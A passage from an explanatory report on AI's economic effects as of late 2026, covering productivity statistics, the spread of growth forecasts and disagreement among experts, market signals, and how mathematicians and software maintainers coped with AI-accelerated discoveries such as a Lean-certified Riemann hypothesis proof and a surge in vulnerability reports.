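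### Many users, little use

The surveys agree much more closely on how much time people spend using AI. More than two thirds of the executives used AI themselves, but for only 1.5 hours a week on average, and American employees reported about 1.8 hours. Both figures are under 5% of a 40-hour week. Use is growing quickly, though. Among British executives, the average rose from 0.9 to 1.4 hours a week in less than a year.

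The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) finds that AI use is widespread across occupations but is the norm for very few tasks. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, and in 40%, at least half do. But fewer than 3% of individual job tasks are done with AI by at least half of the people who perform them.

Hours of use are becoming a worse measure as agents improve, because someone who spends two minutes giving an agent a job that it finishes overnight counts as having used AI for only two minutes. The executives' answers also date from last winter, before the strongest of today's models were released.

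The reported effects are small. In the same survey, 89% of firms said AI had not changed their productivity over the past three years, and the average gain was 0.29%. More than 90% reported no effect on employment. Similarly, 95.7% of businesses told the Census Bureau that AI had not changed their employment over six months, with the rest split almost evenly between more jobs and fewer.

On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or 2.3% in the United States, and to cut employment by 0.7%. The American and British panels have predicted their own sales and staffing well, which is some reason to trust these forecasts. But the highest option was a gain of more than 5%, which Yotzov and colleagues counted as 7.5%, so the average could not have exceeded 7.5% even if every executive had expected productivity to double. The survey shows that most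 firms expect little, since 60% expected no effect at all, but it doesn't show how much the optimists expect.

### Money and official statistics

Revenue is in one way better evidence than a survey answer, because customers have to pay. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), reports that AI developers have grown extremely fast and now make up a noticeable fraction of the American software industry's output. But revenue doesn't measure productivity, because a firm pays the same bill whether the tool saves a thousand hours or none. Revenue also includes personal subscriptions and leaves out free use. And since the price of a given level of ability has been falling five- to tenfold a year, customers could get several times as much work from the models as last year for the same money.

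AI also raises GDP through spending on datacentres, which is easy to mistake for diffusion. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, ran the Federal Reserve's main economic model with and without the construction boom. He estimated that the boom had raised American GDP by only about 0.3%, because most of the equipment is imported, and by about 0.6% once he included the accompanying rise in share prices. Neither effect requires organisations to change how they work. Furman thinks higher productivity is beginning to add to supply as well, but he calls the signs debatable and not large.

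Widespread and useful AI should eventually show up in labour productivity, or output per hour. The first official estimate of US productivity growth in the third quarter of 2026 was an annual rate of 3.6% (Newsroom America, *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026*, 2026). On December 8, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) raised it to 4.9%, the highest since 2020. An annual rate assumes the quarter's growth continues for a year. Productivity rose by about 1.2% in the quarter itself.

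The revision alone amounted to about 0.3% of productivity, as much as the executives credited to AI over three years. A single quarter's figures therefore cannot be used to detect an effect of that size. Longer periods are more informative. Productivity has grown by 2.3% a year since late 2019, up from 1.5% between 2007 and 2019, but this only returns growth to about its 2.2% average since 1947. Manufacturing productivity fell slightly over the past year.

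The timing is also evidence against AI as the main cause of the pickup. ChatGPT came out three years into the period, and Carollo and colleagues conclude that the pickup mostly reflects things that happened before generative AI spread. Furman told Yicai that AI might have added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019. Productivity rose by roughly 14% over those years at the 2.1% a year he measured, so AI would account for about a thirtieth of the rise.

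Other economists see even less. Output per hour can rise because firms buy more equipment or run their people and machines harder. *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (Frey, 2026) cites a San Francisco Fed measure that removes the effect of running people and machines harder, and which grew just 0.2% in the year to the end of 2025. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told Yicai in July that total factor productivity (TFP) was falling in 2026. Both judgements came before the strong third quarter, which makes them look somewhat harsh, though a single quarter is limited evidence.

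Soto and colleagues suggest a better test. If AI were driving productivity growth, productivity should be rising faster in the industries most exposed to AI, such as information and finance, than in construction or hospitality. It is, but it already was before, and there is no clear sign that the gap has widened. Gains found in experiments may not show up in industry data partly because most experiments measure a single task. Writing code faster doesn't help much if the code then waits for the same overworked reviewer. This is the weak-link problem from growth models, occurring inside one company.

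### Software and hospitals

Software is the clearest case of fast adoption. Reported AI use in the Census survey is highest in the information industry and in professional and technical services, where most programming jobs are. British firms in information and communications also reported the largest productivity gain of any sector in the executives' survey, but only 0.8% over three years.

Health care looks almost as quick in the headline figures. In early October, 27.6% of health care and social assistance businesses used AI, three points above the average for all businesses. But in the Census figures, a clinic that uses AI to write letters counts the same as one that lets it decide who gets treatment. Narayanan and Kapoor found that adoption is slow for decisions like the second.

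Hospitals want more radiologists even with AI to help them, so lack of demand doesn't explain the delay. The sepsis tool went wrong even though it had plenty of records to learn from. The records showed what doctors did, and the tool learned to follow the doctors.

The more convincing cause is that some mistakes are harder to undo than others. A programmer can install a new tool right away without asking a regulator. If the tool writes bad code, a test will often catch it, and the programmer can restore the old version. If an alarm in a hospital doesn't sound, a patient may die, and the doctor and hospital may both be liable. They need evidence from their own wards before they rely on a system, and collecting it takes time. Regulation and liability law enforce this caution, but a sensible hospital would want the evidence even without them.

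That account doesn't fit every slow industry. Builders expect little from AI because most of their work is physical, and changing liability law wouldn't let a language model do it. Medicine matters more for compressed progress, however, because Amodei expects the largest benefits there.

### Doing new things

All these measures track whether firms do existing work more efficiently. Frey argues that this alone has never made people rich for long. At Davos in January 2026, he told the World Economic Forum's podcast that if people had done nothing but automate since 1800, they would have productive farms and cheap textiles but no aeroplanes, vaccines, antibiotics or computers. He thinks the computer age also produced too few new products and industries, fewer than the years from 1920 to 1970. This is partly why growth in American output per hour, which reached about 3% a year in the late 1990s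 and early 2000s, slowed again, in his view. In a November 2026 interview with Partridge, in *Carl Benedikt Frey* (2026), he was still warning readers not to expect miracles from AI.

Diane Coyle, an economist at Cambridge, makes a related argument in *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026). Most studies of AI, including Anthropic's scenarios, focus on how much more the economy could produce, but Coyle asks what people will want the extra production for. She writes that growth comes from problems people still want solved, and that a technology stops driving growth once it has solved the problems it addresses.

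Coyle's best example is light. An hour of good reading light took three hours of work to pay for in the mid-19th century and less than half a second by the late 20th, a fall of more than 20,000-fold. Yet electricity generation is only about 2% of Britain's GDP, and printing, which put the monastery scribes out of work, is 0.5%. If AI makes thinking similarly cheap, Coyle expects thinking to shrink as a share of the economy too, and a larger share of spending to go to trust, relationships and things made by hand.

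Electricity's share is small today, but it helped to raise incomes for decades while it spread. A decade of compressed progress would fall in the same period for AI, long before AI became commonplace. Coyle's argument is more convincing about what comes afterwards, and about which discoveries will count, since a material that nobody has a use for adds nothing to income, however capable the AI that found it.

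Frey's condition is less of a problem for Amodei than for companies that use AI only to answer the same emails with fewer people, because a cure for Alzheimer's is the kind of new product Frey has in mind. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues surveyed nearly 750 American executives for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (2026). In a later column on the results, *AI, Productivity, and Work* (2026), they report that the gains so far seem to come mainly from innovation and higher demand rather than from cutting costs. That is mildly encouraging, although the measured gains were smaller than those the executives believed they had made.

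## What do forecasters expect, and why do they disagree?

The executives who expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% were forecasting only for their own firms, three years ahead. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports forecasts for the whole American economy up to 2050. The researchers surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. About half of the AI experts work for AI companies, and the rest study AI policy. Superforecasters have a measured record of unusually accurate predictions, and most of those surveyed earned the title in a tournament sponsored by an American intelligence agency.

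The survey took eight hours on average, so respondents thought about their answers far longer than they would in an ordinary poll. But only about 3% of the 4,866 experts contacted finished it. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary, also titled *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, calls the respondents "leading economists". More than half have at least 1,000 citations, but only two came from the list of Nobel laureates and other famous economists the researchers invited.

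### Growth with and without rapid progress

Respondents divided 100% among three scenarios for what AI would be able to do by 2030:

- In the slow scenario, AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student and handles half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. Economists gave this 39% on average.
- In the moderate scenario, automated laboratories make rapid advances in areas such as solar cells. AI can do almost any freelance programming job that takes five days, and robot taxis can drive wherever people can. Economists gave this 47%.
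- In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. Research that used to take years takes months or even days, and robots can help in any home or factory. Economists gave this 14%.

AI counted as having an ability only if it could perform as cheaply and reliably as a person. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 13%, and the public gave it 18%.

The rapid scenario goes beyond Amodei's powerful AI because it includes capable robots. It also assumes compressed progress in discovery, so the growth forecasts for this scenario are mostly about what happens as discoveries come into use and raise incomes. The table gives each group's median forecast of yearly GDP growth, first weighing all three scenarios and then assuming the rapid one.

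| Group | 2025–29, all scenarios | 2025–29, rapid | 2045–49, all scenarios | 2045–49, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Growth of 2.5% is higher than the 1.9 to 2.1% that most official and private forecasters expected for the same years, but barely above the recent 2.4%. In the rapid scenario, experts of all kinds together expect around 4% by mid-century. The economists' 3.5% would make the economy 25% larger in 2050 than their overall forecast does, but income would have to grow by about 22% a year to fit a century of growth into a decade. Even after rapid progress, the median economist saw only a 10% chance that growth would exceed 7% in the late 2040s.

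Economists expect machines that outperform people at most work to add an extra percentage point to growth. Broadband internet added about that much to American growth in the late 1990s, according to Diane Coyle's column for the Bennett School of Public Policy.

In their written explanations, economists most often said that new technologies take decades to spread. They also mentioned trade wars, an ageing population, lower immigration and shortages of chips and electricity. Slow diffusion explains the forecast for 2025–29 well, but the one for the late 2040s less well. Most of 2025–29 would pass before the AI in the rapid scenario existed. By the late 2040s, firms would have had 15 years or more to reorganise, and economists expect AI to assist with 62% of working hours by 2050 in this scenario. To forecast only 3.5% growth despite this, they must also believe in limits that time doesn't remove,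 such as weak links.

Or perhaps they didn't fully imagine the scenario. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that the survey displayed historical data prominently, which may have kept forecasts close to the past. Some of the most optimistic respondents, by contrast, expected a world so different that American GDP might no longer mean much.

### From 0.07 points to 30%

Published forecasts vary much more than the survey's medians do. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists estimates from economists including Acemoglu and Korinek, from institutions such as Goldman Sachs, the OECD and the Penn Wharton Budget Model, and from Epoch AI's GATE model. The table shows some of these estimates and the assumptions about AI behind each one.

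| Forecast | Effect on yearly growth | What AI does |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | 0.07 points more | Takes over 4.6% of tasks in ten years |
| Penn Wharton, 2025 | 0.15 points more | Takes over 23% of the tasks it could affect |
| OECD, 2025 | 0.4 to 1.3 points more | Spreads quickly through finance, computing and similar services |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | 1.5 points more | Does tasks up to medium difficulty, without robots |
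| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, 2023 | 2.8 points more | Makes mental work 30% more productive and speeds up innovation |
| Korinek and Suh, 2024 | Total growth of 18% | Does every task within 20 years |
| GATE, 2025 | Total growth of 30% | Does most tasks within 20 years |

The figures aren't strictly comparable, since some refer to productivity and others to GDP. When Acemoglu applied Hulten's theorem, he assumed that AI could affect 20% of tasks, that firms would find it profitable to automate 23% of those, and that doing so would save 27% of the labour cost of each. Labour accounts for a little over half of total costs, so these assumptions imply a productivity gain of about 0.7% over ten years.

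Cunningham's chart of these forecasts shows AI insiders in one group and economists and institutions in another. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes the economists' forecasts as almost uniformly below 3% and the insiders' as far higher, with some near 30%. Amodei's 10 to 15% is one of the more cautious insider forecasts.

Cunningham concludes that the two groups disagree "about the AI, not about the economics". Korinek's two estimates support this. In 2023, he and his co-authors assumed AI that makes mental work 30% more productive, and got 2.8 extra percentage points of growth. When he and Suh modelled AI that does everything in 2024, they got growth of 18% a year and a fall in wages of about 85%. The estimates differ because he assumed a more capable AI the second time, not because he had changed sides.

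The people who build a model also don't necessarily believe its output. GATE's lead author, Ege Erdil, said he didn't expect 30% growth in the United States over the next ten years.

### Is the disagreement about AI or about economics?

Karger and colleagues could test Cunningham's reading directly, because they had asked everyone about the same three scenarios. They pooled the economists' forecasts and measured the variance, a standard measure of spread. It splits into two parts:

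total variance = average variance within each scenario + variance between the scenarios' averages

They then split each part again, into one person's uncertainty and disagreement between people. For GDP growth up to 2030, this gives four shares:

- 78.7% is individual economists' uncertainty about growth within a scenario.
- 16.1% is disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario.
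- 4.9% is individual economists' uncertainty about which scenario will happen.
- 0.3% is disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen.

Only the 16.1% and the 0.3% measure disagreement, so about 98% of the disagreement is over how a given level of AI would affect growth, and about 2% is over how capable AI will become. The shares are similar for growth up to 2050.

The survey's other figures show why the second share is so small. A quarter of economists gave the rapid scenario a probability of 6.7% or less, and a quarter gave it 20% or more. But economists expected growth of only 3.3% in that scenario, compared with 2.6% in the moderate one and 2.0% in the slow one. Raising the rapid scenario's probability from 6.7% to 20% therefore adds less than 0.2 percentage points to expected growth. By contrast, the middle half of growth forecasts for the rapid scenario ran from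 2.9% to 4.5%, a gap of 1.6 points.

The two kinds of disagreement are therefore not independent. If economists expected 20% growth from rapid progress, the same 13 points of probability would change their growth forecasts by more than two percentage points. People who are sure that powerful AI would transform the economy can disagree mainly about when it will arrive, but the decomposition shows that most economists aren't sure it would.

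The calculation has some weaknesses. Karger and colleagues had to combine the slow and moderate scenarios, so any disagreement about which of the two will happen counts as disagreement about economics. A quarter of economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 17% or less, and a quarter gave it 60% or more. Even so, that difference accounts for only about a quarter of a percentage point of growth. Two people who accept the rapid scenario may also picture different machines, for example if only one of them expects good robots.

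A more serious limitation is that Cunningham compared economists with insiders, while these figures describe disagreement among economists. The survey's AI experts provide a partial check. They gave the moderate and rapid scenarios a combined probability of 62%, compared with the economists' 61%. But if progress is rapid, they expected growth of 5.3% in the late 2040s, while the economists expected 3.5%. The two groups therefore disagree about how much rapid progress would raise growth. However, the sample may not include the insiders with the most extreme views, some of whom probably expect AI to advance well beyond the rapid scenario.

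Two more pieces of evidence favour Karger and colleagues. A separate panel in February 2026 gave the rapid scenario a higher probability than their respondents had, but made almost the same economic forecasts. Moll and Imas accept that an explosion in AI's abilities is already happening, but still expect growth of 4 to 5%. Most of the gap remains when economists consider the same AI as the insiders, although Cunningham's explanation does fit the published models, which assume different AI.

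### Why hasn't either side persuaded the other?

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 superforecasters and experts on global risks, partly to find out whether the two groups could persuade each other. Participants estimated the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100. According to Asterisk, the median superforecaster began at 5% and the median AI expert at 25%. Participants read each other's arguments, and the organisers rewarded them for predicting the other group's answers. By the end, the superforecasters' median had fallen to 2.5% while the experts' was still 25%, so the two groups were further apart than when they started.

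Participants had dozens of questions to answer, so they may not have spent long enough on this one. The institute followed up with an "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this study of 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The worried group put the chance at 20% and the sceptics at 0.12%. Over two months, each participant spent between 20 and 80 hours on the arguments and had to summarise the other side's case to that side's satisfaction. The forecasts still didn't converge. The study was about catastrophe, so it is only indirect evidence about the dispute over growth, but both disputes involve many of the same questions about AI's speed and power.

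The *Asterisk* essay attributes the disagreement to weak arguments. Its author, evidently the economist Matt Clancy, has been on the sceptical side of this debate for years. In *Does Advanced AI Lead to 10x Faster Economic Growth?*, Clancy introduces a 2023 debate in which he called growth of 20% a year pretty unlikely and his opponent called it pretty likely if AI could do all human mental work. The essay's main example of a weak argument is Jones and Tonetti's model, which gives explosive growth under some assumptions and ordinary growth under others, so people who already favour one set of assumptions have no reason to change their minds. The essay argues that their beliefs come from a lifetime of evidence, most of it unrelated to AI.

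Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, shows how this works:

new odds = old odds × strength of the evidence

The strength of evidence is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A superforecaster who starts at 5% has odds of 1 to 19, and an expert who starts at 25% has odds of 1 to 3. Evidence with a strength of 2 raises the superforecaster to about 10% and the expert to 40%, so they still disagree. Raising the superforecaster to 25% would take evidence with a strength of more than 6.

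Evidence that strong is hard to find. In *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, one participant describes an impression that AI had surpassed under 1% of human cognition a decade earlier and around 10% by 2022, but admits failing to turn this into solid evidence.

But this explanation doesn't account for all of the tournament's results. Weak arguments should barely change people's forecasts, yet the superforecasters halved their odds. The two groups also didn't move in the same direction, as they would have if they had weighed the arguments in the same way. Perhaps the superforecasters trusted one another's judgement more than the experts', or perhaps reading poor arguments for explosive growth made them doubt that good ones existed.

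AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) offers a more hopeful view, tracing the range of forecasts to three assumptions that people can already test. If that is right, the two sides need time to see whether their predictions come true more than they need better arguments, and some of those predictions have already come true or failed.

### Who has been right so far?

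The tournament's participants underestimated AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the probabilities they gave in 2022 with what happened. The first three rows cover tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and the last covers the leading mathematics contest for school pupils.

| What happened | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
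|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| AI's score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| AI's score on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups were wrong in the same direction, but the superforecasters were further off, so the record favours the experts on AI's abilities. If the four results were independent, Bayes' rule would multiply the odds in favour of the experts' view of AI by about 65. The real factor is much smaller, because the same rapid improvement in language models produced all four results.

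Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall across the 38 questions with known answers. Experts were also more optimistic about climate technology, where their optimism made their forecasts less accurate. They expected machines to capture 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million. Specialists may simply be hopeful about their own field, and people can mistake that hope for insight when the field does well.

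Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat a rule that predicts no change. The economists' 2.5% growth is nearly what that rule would give. The rule does well because most things change slowly, but it can't predict a sudden break with the past, and the dispute is about whether one will happen. Accuracy on the short-term questions was unrelated to people's views on long-term risks, so the tournament results don't show which group's forecasts for 2100 deserve more trust.

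Forecasters were also cautious about spending. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* compares estimates of annual growth in spending on the largest AI training runs. Superforecasters expected 6 to 11% and experts 6 to 20%, while Epoch AI used 34 to 91%. The world's AI computing capacity has since grown more than threefold a year. Capacity is a slightly different measure from spending, but its growth makes the tournament's figures look much too low.

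Amodei has tended to err in the other direction. He wrote in 2024 that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026, though it might take much longer. That year is almost over, and no publicly known system meets his whole definition. His prediction wasn't wrong, because he gave 2026 only as the earliest date, but very few outcomes could have contradicted it.

Amodei's prediction about programming was more definite. In March 2025 he told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it in twelve. Six months later, AI was writing far less than 90% of most programmers' code. That October, Amodei said the prediction had come true inside Anthropic. The eightfold rise in the code its contributors merge makes this plausible for 2026 at least. If they were still writing as much by hand as they used to, AI was producing seven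 eighths of the total, or 88%. His prediction was about right for his own company but much too early for everyone else, as slow diffusion would lead us to expect.

Karger and colleagues cite another of his predictions, which is not yet resolved. In 2025 he suggested that AI could push unemployment to 10 to 20% within five years. Economists expect 5% in 2030, or 6% even if AI progress is rapid.

The *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, is holding up better than most sceptics expected. In the scenario, AI makes the leading company's research on methods 50% faster by early 2026 and three times as fast by January 2027. Cotra concluded from METR's evidence from Anthropic that methods were improving two to three times as fast by the autumn of 2026, which is close to the scenario's pace if she is right. The hardest tests are still to come. In the scenario, AI beats the best human programmers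 at everything by March 2027, but in November 2026 maintainers would have rejected about half of the best public model's code changes on FrontierCode.

Some commentators argue that records like these should make everyone take the insiders more seriously. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, says that people with impressive forecasting records take imminent superintelligence seriously. According to a summary of Matthews's essay *The AI People Have Been Right a Lot*, Cotra, Wildeford and Aschenbrenner each came closer than the consensus, and their errors were mostly underestimates. But we remember these forecasters partly because they were right, so a fair test would also count those who made equally bold predictions and who are now rarely quoted.

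Nearly all of these successful forecasts are also about what AI can do. Aschenbrenner's 30% growth has not yet appeared in any country's statistics. Economists disagree mostly about how AI's abilities will translate into income, so even a perfect record of forecasting benchmark results would leave most of their disagreement unresolved.

### What market prices imply

Investors lose money when they are wrong, so their expectations are worth comparing with the forecasters'. In 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish proposed looking at real interest rates, which are interest rates after inflation. If people expect to be much richer in 20 years, they have less reason to save now, and lenders have to offer more to attract savings. If people expect to be dead, they have little reason to save either. A standard formula combines the two:

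real interest rate ≈ impatience + γ × expected growth + yearly risk of extinction

Here γ (gamma) measures how quickly extra income loses its value to people as they get richer. With impatience of 1% a year, a γ of 1, growth of 2% and no risk of extinction, the rate is 3%. If people expected growth of 15%, it would be 16%. If they expected 2% growth but a 5% risk of extinction every year, it would be 8%. Expecting either rapid growth or a substantial extinction risk from AI therefore implies high rates. The three economists found that long-term rates were not especially high, and inferred that markets did not expect transformative AI within about 30 years.

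The inference has several weak points. A few traders who expect explosive growth can't easily push up the interest rate on 30-year loans, because they might have to wait many years to be proved right. The formula also depends on who gets richer. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, workers as a group earn slightly less than they would without AI, and people who fear for their jobs tend to save more, which lowers interest rates. High rates today wouldn't prove that investors expect explosive growth either, because government borrowing and datacentre construction also raise them.

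High prices for AI shares show that investors expect AI to be profitable, but they may be weak evidence about economic growth. If investors want a return of 5%, Anthropic can justify its first-day value of $1.75 trillion by eventually earning about $88 billion a year, roughly 0.3% of American GDP. One very successful company could earn that much in an economy growing at 2.5%.

Prices also can't show whether investors expect AI to go well or badly. The economist Tyler Cowen challenged people worried about AI to name investments that would follow from their fears. In response, Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, reports that the advice he has heard from them is mostly to buy, including Nvidia shares and options that pay out only if the whole stock market rises sharply. They expect AI to become enormously powerful first, and an investor can profit from that even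 if disaster follows. Nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will die out, so the price of those options mainly reflects how likely investors think a boom is.

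## How have institutions coped where AI has already sped up discovery?

By December 2026, AI had already sped up discovery in a few fields, and mathematicians, software maintainers, cryptographers and hurricane forecasters were having to deal with the results. The size of the increase in discoveries is a poor guide to how well they coped. Mathematicians saw an enormous increase, but they are managing better than the volunteers who maintain free software, even though the number of recorded software flaws has only about doubled.

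Most discoveries need somebody to check them or act on them. When they arrive faster than those people can work, a queue forms:

growth of the queue = arrivals − completions

A better AI model raises arrivals. It shortens the queue only if it raises completions by more.

### Mathematics

A mathematical journal usually asks one or two specialists to referee a paper, which can take them months. Assigning two referees to each of the 372 papers OpenAI published on October 6 would require 744 reviews. For the most famous results, mathematicians have instead turned first to the proof checker Lean.

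The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was the hardest test of this approach. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, describes 17.4 million lines of code in more than 175,000 files, only one of which contained any comments. The code was seven times the size of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of formal mathematics. Even so, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in about a day, using four criteria that the Xena Project, a blog on formal proof, had published eight days before the proof appeared:

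1. The statement is right. Experts had already vetted Mathlib's wording of the hypothesis.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same output.
3. The code proves that statement and no other. Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's wording.
4. The proof is valid. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it. Two of them come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false one.

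*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records a series of checks run at MIT with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. One independent checker processed the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

Understanding the proof is taking longer. Volunteers tried to shorten the code by deleting whatever the final theorem didn't use, but this would have removed only about 8%, and their trimmed version never compiled. They found that the final argument makes up just 6.6% of the code. The rest builds the tools for it, including much established theory that Mathlib lacked.

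Luke Sernau of Anthropic then rewrote the proof with colleagues and Claude within a week of its release. Jay reports that there are two editions. The readable one has about 300,000 lines of code, with explanations and a guide. The compact one has about 76,000 lines and compiles in an hour or two on an ordinary computer, whereas the original took 21 hours on a powerful one.

Jay estimates that 76,000 lines correspond to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics, assuming the original's 14.7 million lines correspond to 250,000 pages. This estimate is probably too low, because compact code fits more into each line. The same ratio gives about 5,000 pages for the readable edition. A specialist could look things up in either version, but few people will read one from start to finish.

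Assigning credit takes even longer. Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) notes that the proof still lacks a complete human exposition and recognition from the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution. The institute's rules require publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians. A four-page note and a code library may not count as the publication that starts the two-year wait. There is also no settled way to divide the credit among Levent Alpöge, the model, the company that trained it, and the people whose published ideas it recombined.

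These delays do little damage. A student whose thesis problem is solved overnight has a real grievance, but nobody is harmed while a theorem goes unexplained. It also helped that the company behind the proof did much of the work of cleaning it up, after volunteers had failed to.

### Software security

A published software security flaw normally gets an identifier called a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026), from a German site for IT professionals, reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVEs for 2026 by November 13. Another tracker listed 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of the increase to AI-assisted searching.

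The pace also picked up during the year. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, counted 57,883 in the first eight months, or about 7,200 a month. Subtracting that count from the lower November total gives roughly 16,000 a month after August. Part of the growth is administrative, because more organisations are now allowed to issue identifiers. But serious flaws in well-known software have also increased. Emberson (2026) found in *Disclosed CVEs* that notable organisations disclosed about 1,300 flaws of high or critical severity in June, around 3.5 times the previous monthly record.

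For each flaw, the people who maintain the program have to confirm it and write a fix, called a patch, and then everyone who runs the program has to install the patch. A rich company can do the first part much faster. Microsoft averaged about 100 security advisories a month before June, then issued 975 in September and 1,415 in October, according to figures from Cisco's research unit Talos cited in Martin Hinton's *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (2026). The October total was higher than the total for a normal year. Microsoft bundles its fixes, so customers don't install each one separately, but they still have to check that the bundle doesn't break anything.

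Free software often depends on a few volunteers, and there the queue is easy to see. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its Mythos model to look for flaws in important programs. Anthropic also reports flaws to free software projects itself and keeps a public ledger of them. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives the state of the ledger on November 2, as analysed by VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity:

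| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws found | 37,966 |
| Listed in the public ledger | 7,349 |
| Left after removing duplicates and withdrawn entries | 5,276 |
| Reported to maintainers but not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Marked fixed | 217 |

Garrity's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026) reports that Anthropic recorded only 15 more fixes between September 8 and November 2, while findings grew by almost 12,000. At that rate, maintainers would need about 49 years to fix the 4,866.

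The 49-year figure is a sign that the ledger lags behind reality. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) compared Garrity's figures with Anthropic's dashboard, which counts 629 flaws that maintainers have patched, whether or not they replied to the report. That is only about one in eight of the 5,087 flaws reported. The site also notes that VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities and that the count leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft fix quietly in their own products. Many of the reports may also be too recent to expect a fix.

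In October, Anthropic had found more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities, but people had reviewed only about 6,000 of them, according to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). It responded by offering a scanner that maintainers can ask to use. Maintainers who want all their reports at once can get them before anyone has checked them. Anthropic has sent out nearly 5,000 of these unchecked reports, which reduces its backlog but leaves the checking to maintainers.

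#### One overloaded project

Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a free data-transfer program that runs inside a vast number of devices. In September 2025, he wrote in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) that curl's seven-person security team received three or four reports a week. Assessing each report took from hours to several days and usually occupied several team members. Thirteen months later, in *Daniel's week October 24, 2026* (Stenberg, 2026), he described a period when the team received about ten reports a day.

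Suppose each report takes six hours of work (an invented figure). Four a week would take 24 hours, which seven people can easily share. Seventy a week would take 420 hours, or 60 hours per person, not including time spent on fixes.

The reports have also become harder to dismiss. Anthropic says maintainers used to receive mostly rubbish from language models and now receive good bug reports. A plausible report can take a day to reject, compared with a minute for rubbish. Stenberg analysed 34 reports that Anthropic sent to curl and found that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities and six described minor ones. Outside reviewers judged 94.2% of the Glasswing findings they examined to be genuine, but they had examined only 17% of the total, and they counted as genuine both duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't want to fix. The curl results don't refute that figure, because they come from one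 unusually well-inspected program, but they show that an average can be a poor guide to what a particular maintainer receives.

The curl team has changed how it works. Stenberg (2026), in *Daniel's week October 16, 2026*, reports that it put out its October release after six weeks instead of the usual eight and published 24 vulnerabilities with it. The team now lets each contributor have only two proposed changes open at a time. Since October 26 it has also handled flaws of low and medium severity in public, where anyone can help. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, admits that this gives attackers a slightly longer opportunity, and calls the change part of a "survival strategy". The team can't ignore minor flaws, because if it refuses to give a real flaw an identifier, somebody else can issue one on appeal.

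KIberblick's own small search for flaws went much better. It reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. The number of reports per project doesn't explain the difference, since KIberblick averaged eight and Anthropic averaged 7.5. KIberblick credits its practice of confirming every flaw before reporting it and including a demonstration. It may also have picked more responsive projects, but its explanation fits what happened at curl.

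#### Shorter deadlines

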